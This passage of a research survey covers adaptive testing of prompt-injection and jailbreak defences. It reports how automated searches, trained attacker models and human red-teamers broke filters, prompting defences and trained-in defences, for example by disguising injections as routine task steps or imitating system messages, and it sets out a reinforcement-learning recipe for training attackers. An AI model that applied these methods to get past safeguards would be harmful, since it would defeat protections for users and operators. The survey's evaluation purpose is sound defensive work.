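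| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
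| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The GPT-5 Mini column is the clearest example of a stored attack missing vulnerabilities. The template never succeeded against this model, with or without an added defence, so all eight set-ups would have scored perfectly on a fixed test set. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

The team reports that attack success against the prompting defences rose from about 1% to above 95%. The 1% is a best case, from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained by its developers to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the template attack, which succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

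PIGuard held up best of the filters, but it also blocked legitimate work. Gemini completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard. The injections that got past the filters often looked like routine office instructions, which a filter could block only by also blocking more harmless text. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which helped it find these injections.

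MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of how MELON worked. It happened to find some injections that took effect only in the first run. When the team added a full description of MELON, the search targeted such injections and its success rate rose to 95%.

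The team tested the other four defences on the benchmarks their developers had used. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the trained attacker reached an ASR of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack reached 96% against RPO. The trained attacker also succeeded against StruQ in every case. Against Data Sentinel, it avoided detection every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

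The benchmarks, scoring rules and attackers varied, so these percentages cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, and the team did not try to rank them. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also allowed the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take. The figures might therefore be too pessimistic for a developer worried only about casual attackers. In the AgentDojo tests, however, the large computing budget mattered less than its size suggests. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the set-up, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

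Automated scoring can also inflate the results of a new attack. Against StruQ, the trained attacker at one point learned to repeat a string many times, which scored highly because language models tend to copy repeated text. The team checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

### People compared with automated search

Competition participants typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They did not know whether a defence was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

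Human participants and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and a single success counted as breaking it, while the search ran only once per scenario. The search's results varied a good deal from run to run, so repeated runs would probably have raised its score.

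The search did about as well as a committed individual. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. However, the search still missed attacks that somebody in a large group could find.

The share of submissions that succeeded is much less useful, because participants differed in skill, chose how much effort to spend on each challenge and often resubmitted attacks that had already worked. Against MELON it was at most 2.4% on any model, although participants eventually beat the defence. In one Spotlighting challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the defence and 28.8% without it, but this does not mean that Spotlighting helped the attackers. The study's tables also give a success rate of 0.0% for a few challenges, which is hard to reconcile with the statement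 that participants beat every challenge, unless rounding hides rare successes.

### Why training on stored attacks failed

The failure of Meta SecAlign is the most relevant to adversarial training. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the new search reached 96%. They had trained Llama 3.3 70B on simulated injections. For each training example, they used a fixed template to insert an instruction from an unrelated example at the start or end of the data, then trained the model to prefer an answer that ignored the inserted instruction.

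These fixed, unoptimised attacks had all three weaknesses described earlier, and the model learned to resist injections of that form. Training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's template from 35% on the original Llama to 5%, but reduced that of the new search only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries the search needed rose from 14 to 37.

The trained attacker usually beat StruQ and similar defences by imitating messages from the system that runs the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares this with the history of image classifiers. Training classifiers on precomputed or weak attacks also failed, while optimising new attacks at every training step gave real but limited robustness.

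Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tested that explanation directly. Two of them, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, had helped to develop Meta SecAlign, and they accept that adaptive attacks broke it. They identify weak training attacks as one cause and the training objective as another. Under certain assumptions, Meta SecAlign's training is equivalent to maximising:

$$\text{reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{attacked}})\;\|\;\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{attacked}})\big)$$

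Here π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is the original, undefended model. The reward is for secure answers. The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's, and β sets the penalty for that movement. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's general ability, but on attacked inputs the original model tends to obey the attacker, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards insecure behaviour. Chen and colleagues replaced the last term with π₀(· | x_clean), the original model's answers to the same input without the injection. The penalty then pulls the new model towards useful, secure answers.

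They changed the two things separately. They generated the stronger training attacks with an automated search that made 240 attempts per example. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a different search, which made up to 800 attempts. They tested on SEP, a benchmark that plants an instruction in the text a model has to process.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Template attacks, original objective (Meta SecAlign's method) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
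| Optimised attacks, original objective | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Optimised attacks, new objective | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Better training attacks account for a large part of the improvement on Llama, which supports the explanation in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The Qwen results complicate that explanation. Chen and colleagues generated new attacks against Llama as it changed, but for Qwen they reused attacks stored from the Llama run, and these still helped a great deal, especially with the new objective. Stored attacks can therefore be useful for training if they are well optimised. Meta SecAlign's attacks were poor mainly because they were simple, and only partly because they were fixed.

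### Defences re-tested in 2026

Chen and colleagues also repeated the AgentDojo search on their own model. The code for *The Attacker Moves Second* had not been released, so they rebuilt the attack, and one of the original researchers confirmed the reproduction. In 80 cases with Qwen3.6 27B as the underlying model, the search succeeded 81.3% of the time without defensive training, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign's method and 8.8% with the new method. The new method did much better than the earlier one, but its developers ran the test themselves, and one of them, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the original search.

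Seven cases still failed. In many of the remaining successful attacks, on this benchmark and a second one, the injected text presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. It is harder to train a model to resist this than to resist a blunt command to ignore the user, because the model has to judge whether the user would have authorised the step.

A companion defence from the same Berkeley group shows the danger of testing with only one new attacker. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier methods learned too little because they gave one score to a whole answer, even when part of it served the user and part served the attacker. Their method scores each word or word fragment separately. They tested it with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model against each defended model. PISmith succeeded on 94.0% of examples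 against Meta SecAlign's method and 9.0% against theirs. About two months later, Chen and colleagues trained a model with the same method and data but attacked it with the search, which succeeded on 86.7% of examples. PISmith had ten attempts per example at test time and the search had up to 800, which may explain part of the difference, but the 9.0% still measured resistance only to PISmith, not to attackers in general.

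*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, also tried PISmith. In most set-ups PISmith failed to find a successful attack, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not present this as evidence of robustness. A later section covers how to tell a robust model from a weak attacker.

*AttriGuard* (2026), which tries to work out what caused each of an agent's tool calls, has a better result. Its developers attacked it with a search adapted from *The Attacker Moves Second*, and inspected the attempts to confirm that the attacker was responding to the defence. The search succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini (6.56%) and 6 of 61 on Llama (9.84%). Several competing defences did much worse against it than they had against stored attacks. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini figure runs from about 3% to 16%, and it doesn't account for better attacks.

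Jailbreak defences have also proved less robust than first reported. JBShield examines a language model's internal activity and flags a prompt only when two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, are both high. As with the thirteen image defences, its developers had tried an adaptive attack, but a poor one. It was aimed at these signals, and they reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a better attack, which only has to keep one of the two signals low. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to correct the model's response, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

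Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that checks several layers of the model together. Their best attack on it, with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They measured the 7% themselves, so it is about as reliable as JBShield's original 0%, although they used a stronger attack.

Smaller falls also occur. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested several defences on Qwen3 4B and compared the most successful stored attack on each with the most successful adaptive attack. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with stored attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the best defences against stored attacks, but adaptive attacks on this group reached success rates of up to 50%. These rates are serious, but well below those in *The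 Attacker Moves Second*. The two papers used different models, attackers and budgets, so the size of the fall depends on the re-evaluation as well as on the defence.

### Commercial models and defences outside the model

Commercial models show the same gap without any added defence. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a stored injection and then with up to 64 attempts, each revised in response to the agent. The stored injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%.

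| Agent's model | ASR of stored injections | ASR after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |

The stored injections gave the wrong ranking of these three models. Sonnet 5 looked the weakest on them but was the strongest once the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate also depended on the type of harm. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application, rather than just give a false answer, the rate was 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

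Newer models do better, but their measured robustness still depends on the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust model tested. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had its full budget.

Some developers therefore put the defence in ordinary software outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A filter suits this task because the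 developers know exactly which secrets to look for. It would have more trouble recognising a misleading summary or an unauthorised payment that looked normal.

Another approach, used by CaMeL, is to have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text cannot change the plan. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out defences of this kind because its attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only tasks that an agent can plan without first seeing the data, and they make the agent less useful on others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for CaMeL and similar defences in which the attacker knows the rules that the software enforces. It treats as an open question whether their attack success rates would stay low under a strong attack optimised against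 them.

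## Choosing how new the test attacks must be

A test attack can be new in two ways. It may come from an attacker that took no part in training, and the attacker may have built it against the finished model instead of an earlier one. Many tests are new in only one of these ways. For example, an attack that an outsider wrote last year is independent of the training attacks, but the outsider may have built it against an earlier model.

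The table lists six sources of test attacks, ordered roughly by how independent they are of training, and shows how each affects the three errors described earlier.

| Source of test attacks | Main cost | Stale examples | Narrow coverage | Weak search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples, replayed | One run of the model per example | Remain | Remains | Remains |
| Standard algorithm, run on the new model | Computation for each model | Removed | Remains, beyond the algorithm's own methods | Reduced |
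| Attack families, tasks or domains held out of training | Loss of useful training data | Remain, if the attacks are stored | Reduced | Remains |
| Training-time attacker, run again | Queries to the new model | Removed | Remains | Reduced by a larger budget |
| Fresh attacker | A new training or optimisation run | Removed | Reduced | Reduced most |
| People attacking the new model | Pay, time and recruitment | Removed | Reduced most | Reduced, though people make few attempts |

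### Replaying stored attacks

Replaying a stored set of attacks requires the fewest resources and is the easiest test to repeat. An automated search may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a small difference between two models could be due to luck. A fixed set avoids this because every model is tested on the same attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several models on two fixed sets of prompt injections. One contains known attacks on connectors, which let a model read from services such as the user's email and calendar. The other contains similar but stronger attacks on web search and function calling. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted. Sol is the flagship version of GPT-5.6.

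| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

Scores on the connector set improved greatly between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the set could no longer distinguish the later models from each other. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the set, yet Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red reliably broke GPT-5.5.

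A saturated test set can still catch regressions. The connector score was again 100% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update. OpenAI had retired both sets as saturated by September, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but it still checked the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

A fixed test set can favor new models over old ones if its attacks were written to break the old ones. OpenAI's fixed set for Astra consists of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity that GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Part of Astra's lead comes from this choice of targets. A fairer comparison would use two models that the attackers had not targeted. Wallace and colleagues came closer to this when they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's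 training on GPT versions that were not used in that training. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions.

### Running a standard attack on the new model

A standard attack algorithm builds new examples for each model, so the examples cannot be out of date, and the evaluator does not have to design an attack. For image classifiers, the usual choice is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Each one targets only the images on which the previous attacks failed to fool the model.

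1. A gradient attack takes many small steps to raise the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the size of its steps automatically.
2. The same attack runs with a different loss, based on the gap between the network's score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a particular wrong label.
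4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that help.

The combination protects against several kinds of weak search. Cross-entropy can rise without changing the classifier's answer, as in the earlier ten-label example. The gap-based loss is closer to the attacker's goal of changing that answer. Square Attack can succeed when a network's gradients are misleading.

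In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard that had more than 120 evaluations by 2021. They evaluate models by running AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. For almost all the models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists that result in a separate column.

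RobustBench accepts only classifiers on which AutoAttack is likely to be reliable. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These rules would exclude several of the obfuscated-gradient defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, such as thermometer encoding and random resizing. A developer with such a defence needs an adaptive attack, because no standard attack works well across all of these defences.

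AutoAttack can also overestimate the robust accuracy of a classifier that meets the rules. It measured 18.50% for one network, but Square Attack, which does not use the network's weights, had lowered the figure by more than ten percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished. This was suspicious because an attack with access to the weights should usually do better than one without. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now flags results that may be unreliable. Developers can also adapt their defences to a public, unchanging attack, so the leaderboard's maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

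Older and weaker standard attacks give much less reliable results. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) examined software-engineering methods that search for inputs on which a network fails, then "repair" the network by training on them. One method chooses images by neuron coverage, the share of the network's internal units that the images activate. The researchers took an undefended CIFAR10 classifier with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack and gave it further adversarial training against a ten-step gradient attack, either alone or with extra images from one of several methods.

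| Further training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Multi-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 86.5% | 68.9% | 85.0% | 36.6% |
| With standard image alterations added | 85.2% | 82.1% | 82.3% | 33.1% |
| With images chosen by neuron coverage | 75.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 23.8% |

Under the one-step attack, the neuron-coverage network looks about as robust as the network with adversarial training alone (67.9% against 68.9%), but under AutoAttack it is almost 13 points behind. The network trained with image alterations comes first by a wide margin under the one-step attack, but second under AutoAttack. A weak attack can therefore overstate robustness and lead a developer to choose the wrong training method. None of the 30 software-engineering papers that Ghamizi and colleagues surveyed used the strongest attacks available.

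They also ran AutoAttack on five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. Robust accuracy ranged from 49.25% to 66.56%, so even the best network failed on about a third of the images.

Language models have no equally established standard attack, but evaluators can use general software for improving prompts. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three optimisers from DSPy, a toolkit developers normally use to make models better at useful tasks. The optimisers rewrote a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it, to make its answers to harmful requests more dangerous. GPT-5.1 scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous).

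With a plain system prompt, Qwen3 8B had an average judged danger score of 0.090 and looked safer than Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.215. After the most effective optimiser had run, Qwen was more dangerous, at 0.792 against 0.623. The choice of optimiser also mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.046 to 0.103 with one and to 0.347 with another. These scores are not attack success rates, and the attacks assume control of the system prompt, which a developer has but an ordinary user of a finished product usually does not.

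### Holding out attack families, tasks and domains

Developers can keep a whole family of attacks, a type of task or a domain out of training and use it only for testing. This shows whether the model's resistance carries over to something it was not trained on. In the earlier four-strategy example, a developer could hold out strategy B and get a fair test of it. The test would still miss strategy D, because developers cannot hold out an attack they have not thought of.

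The method takes few resources to run, but the developer gives up training data that might have made the model more robust. The held-out attacks also become less useful if developers choose between training methods by their scores on these attacks, because the next model is then partly fitted to the test.

Evaluators need to use different original inputs, as well as different attacks, for training and testing. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained one network with images chosen by neuron coverage and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 62.7% when the test used the same original images as the retraining and 50.4% when it used different ones. Seven of the 30 papers in their survey had reused images in this way. An agent tested on the same email task it was trained on could have the same advantage.

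A developer can also test with prompts from an attacker that it did not use for training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set for Astra came from an attacker model that supplied no training data. This removes one link between training and testing, but the prompts may still be outdated because they targeted earlier GPT models.

### Running the training-time attacker again

The opposite choice is to generate new attacks by running the training-time attacker on the finished model. This takes queries but no new design work. It shows whether the model has learned to resist the attacker or only the examples the attacker had already produced. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, this test showed that two retrained classifiers were still vulnerable, even though they had scored about 90% on held-out attacked images.

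Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the model has trained against the same attacker. In Ghamizi and colleagues' table, the multi-step attack is the same type as the one used in training. The network with adversarial training alone was 85.0% accurate against it, almost as high as its clean accuracy, but only 36.6% accurate under AutoAttack. The simpler one-step attack also lowered accuracy more than the multi-step one, which suggests that the multi-step search had stopped working properly on this network.

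An attacker model can adapt to the new model's responses, but it still tends to produce the kinds of attacks it was rewarded for earlier, and the new model has learned to resist many of them.

### Fresh attackers and human attackers

A fresh attacker is trained against the finished model, so it can develop strategies that gave the training-time attacker no advantage. The next section explains how to train one. The computation required varies enormously. GPT-Red, which had to work against many models and tasks, took about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. An attacker for one model and a few tasks could take much less. Search without training can also require a lot of computation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about a month, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks,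 which work across many harmful requests.

Human attackers are the most likely to try something outside every existing category, but they are slow. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), which announced the attacker, that human exercises cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants, but Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that it would not consider. People offer this advantage only if they attack the new model, because human attacks from an old competition are stored examples like any others.

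Because the methods differ so much in the effort they require, an evaluator can use them at different stages. Stored attacks take little enough effort to run on every version of a model during development, and a standard algorithm or the training-time attacker can test each candidate for release. A developer who wants to claim that a model resists attackers in general, not only known attacks, needs to test it against a fresh attacker, human attackers or both.

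### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 combined several of these methods. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each round of its self-play against the defending models, the system chose a task, one defender and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside server. It also chose where the attack would appear, usually in the result of a tool call.

The range of defenders affected what GPT-Red learned. In early experiments, attackers trained against a single defender often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed its successful attacks on models they had not targeted. Many of the attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

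After GPT-Red finished training against models up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The table shows GPT-5.6's results on the main prompt injection tests.

| Test attacks | Who made them | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a stored set, held-out datasets and the held-out coding domain | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% in each test and 89% in the best |
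| Stored attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | A related attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Stored attacks from a 2025 competition | People | Resisted 100% |
| New indirect injections | GPT-Red, with queries to GPT-5.6 | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| New direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol |

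TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the indirect rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The automatic grader recorded one success among the competition attacks, but human reviewers found that this was a grading error.

GPT-5.6 did worse on some of the stored attacks than on the new ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. However, the tests used different scenarios and selected attacks differently. OpenAI had selected the stronger half of the stored set by success rate, while the figures for new attacks average over every attempt, including the poor ones. A stored set can therefore be a demanding test if its makers keep only the best attacks, although it still leaves out attacks designed for the new model.

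The average over attempts also doesn't show how many scenarios an attacker could break by trying repeatedly. Suppose that attempts on a scenario are independent and that 3.77% of all attempts succeed. Then 20 attempts per scenario would break about 54% of scenarios if all are equally vulnerable, but only 3.77% if the successes all come from a few scenarios where every attempt succeeds. The real figure could be anywhere between these two.

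The competition result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists the attacks people used in late 2025, but the participants wrote those attacks months before the model's release and could not adapt to it. In the tests with new attacks, GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. None of the five results comes from an attacker that was both independent of GPT-5.6's training and able to adapt to the finished model.

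Wallace and colleagues do not report training any attacker against the final GPT-5.6, though their experiments suggest that doing so could have found more weaknesses. When they trained an attacker without also training the defenders, it became better than a self-play attacker against the model it practised on, but worse against others. Being worse against other models would be a drawback in an attacker meant to supply varied training data, but it matters much less for testing one finished model. A strategy that GPT-Red dropped because it failed on GPT-5.5, or because something else worked better, might succeed on GPT-5.6.

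GPT-Red's skill also seems to be general. During self-play, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, and GPT-Red succeeded in scenarios unlike those it had trained on. Its low success rate on GPT-5.6 therefore probably reflects a large improvement in the model, but that rate does not show how much a new attacker could still find.

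GPT-5.6's jailbreak results support this caution about coverage. OpenAI used GPT-Red to supply prompt injections for GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks hidden in images. In a separate test, adaptive attackers tried to jailbreak the model over several turns, and OpenAI found that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still revising that test and called the results directional, but the large improvement against prompt injection did not carry over to these jailbreaks.

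### Later tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, again included jailbreaks over several turns, but with more independent attackers. The attackers could respond to Astra's answers. OpenAI had kept them out of training and describes them as quite different from those used in training. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes a case only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of robustness than its score on the fixed jailbreak set. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect its products.

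For prompt injection, OpenAI continued to use the GPT-Red method in both training and evaluation. Average robustness to indirect attacks across queries rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The share of successful attacks therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

An outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 prompt-injection arenas. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, about a threefold reduction. Counting successes over 15 attempts instead of one does not by itself explain why the improvement was smaller. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally difficult, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, about a 3.5-fold reduction.

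One possible explanation is that training helped most against attacks like GPT-Red's. But the scenarios, the selection of attacks and the safeguards also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that explanation is right. Gray Swan's test is independent of OpenAI's attacker, but its attacks come from a stored collection. A new attacker working directly against Astra might succeed more often.

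Anthropic also uses adaptive attacks with repeated attempts. SuperAlign reports the company's results from testing Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, with an attack tool called Shade. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes, with or without the safeguards. The same model can therefore look secure or highly vulnerable, depending on the task and the number of attempts.

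## Training a new attacker against the finished model

An evaluator can train a fresh attacker without seeing the defended model's weights, as long as they can query the model and score its responses. The work has seven steps:

1. Freeze the model along with its filters, system prompt and other safeguards.
2. Fix the threat model, the test for success and the attack budget.
3. Choose the model that will become the attacker.
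4. Train it against the frozen model.
5. Test it on goals and tasks that it did not see in training.
6. Check the successful attacks by hand.
7. Group them by strategy.

### Setting up the test

If the developer changes the model or one of its filters while the attacker is training, attacks found before the change may no longer work. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) argues that a fixed target is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it.

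A test of the whole system shows how well it resists attack, but not which part is responsible. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a test platform that sends every attack to the model, even when a filter blocks it, and scores the undelivered response. In one run of 30 attacks, a deliberately minimal defence blocked nothing but had a perfect defence rate, because the model itself refused every attack.

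The test for success also determines the attacker's reward, so the attacker will learn to exploit any mistakes in the test. Shen and colleagues give the model made-up secrets and check whether those secrets appear in its response, so that they can tell a real leak from a secret the model invented. In GPT-Red's jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and that only asked the model to reword or translate it.

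In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe attackers that were trained on a single goal and rewarded by an automatic detector. These attackers tended to write simple attacks that exploited the detector. The problem largely went away when the researchers used many goals and had a language model judge the attacks using a separate scoring guide for each goal.

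The attack budget needs to include queries made during training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested each attacker with eight attacks per harmful request, but each training run had already generated 36,864 attacks. Reporting only the eight would greatly understate the effort. However, the hardware was modest, as each job ran on a single A100 chip.

### How freezing the model simplifies the problem

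When an attacker and a defender train together, each learns against an opponent that keeps changing. If the attacker's success rate falls, the attacker may have got worse or the defender may have improved. When the defender is frozen, only the attacker changes, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Gleave and colleagues show this for games. Let s be the current state of the game, a_α the attacker's move and a_v the victim's move. The function T gives the probabilities of the next state. If the victim always chooses its moves according to the same policy, π_v, the attacker faces:

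$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$$

The victim's move no longer appears on the left-hand side because it is now part of the environment. The victim may still act at random, as long as the probabilities do not change during training. The attacker is not given those probabilities, so it has to learn by playing.

The equivalent problem for a language model is to maximise the attacker's average reward:

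$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid p)}\big[\,V(p)\,S(g,y)\,\big]$$

Here g is a goal, p is an attack that the attacker π_φ writes for it, and y is the response of M, the frozen model with its safeguards. V(p) is 1 if the attack is allowed under the threat model and 0 otherwise. S(g, y) scores how fully the response achieves the goal, from 0 to 1. Training changes only φ, the attacker's weights.

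*PISmith* (2026) treats prompt injection as a problem of this kind. Its attacker, which broke Meta SecAlign's method in an earlier example, has only black-box access to the defended model M. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt but no gradient from M, so it also works when M includes a filter or other ordinary software.

### One update of the attacker

Most of these language-model attackers learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The advantage of attempt i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

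$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the attacker makes four attempts at one goal, and a judge rates each response from 0 to 10 for relevance to the goal (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d). *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines such ratings into a score of a(c + d)/200, so an irrelevant response scores zero however detailed it is. The ratings in this table are invented.

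| Attempt | Model's response | a, c, d | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 2 | Gives a vague answer | 8, 2, 3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | Gives much of what the attacker wanted | 10, 6, 6 | 0.60 | +1.63 |
| 4 | Answers a different question in detail | 0, 0, 9 | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean score is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so the advantage of attempt 3 is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.245 = 1.63. The update makes the wording of attempt 3 more probable and the wording of attempts 1 and 4 less probable. Attempt 2 scored exactly the mean, so it has no direct effect.

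Two limits stop a few attempts from changing the attacker too much. Tava and Bullwinkel et al. both clip the change in each token's probability at 20%. If the attacker gave a token in attempt 3 a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't improve the training objective any further. A KL penalty, like the one in Meta SecAlign's training, also helps keep the attacker close to the original language model.

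The advantages depend only on relative differences within the group, so they would be the same if all four scores were ten times smaller. This helps early in training, when even the best attempts score poorly, but it also magnifies small errors by the judge.

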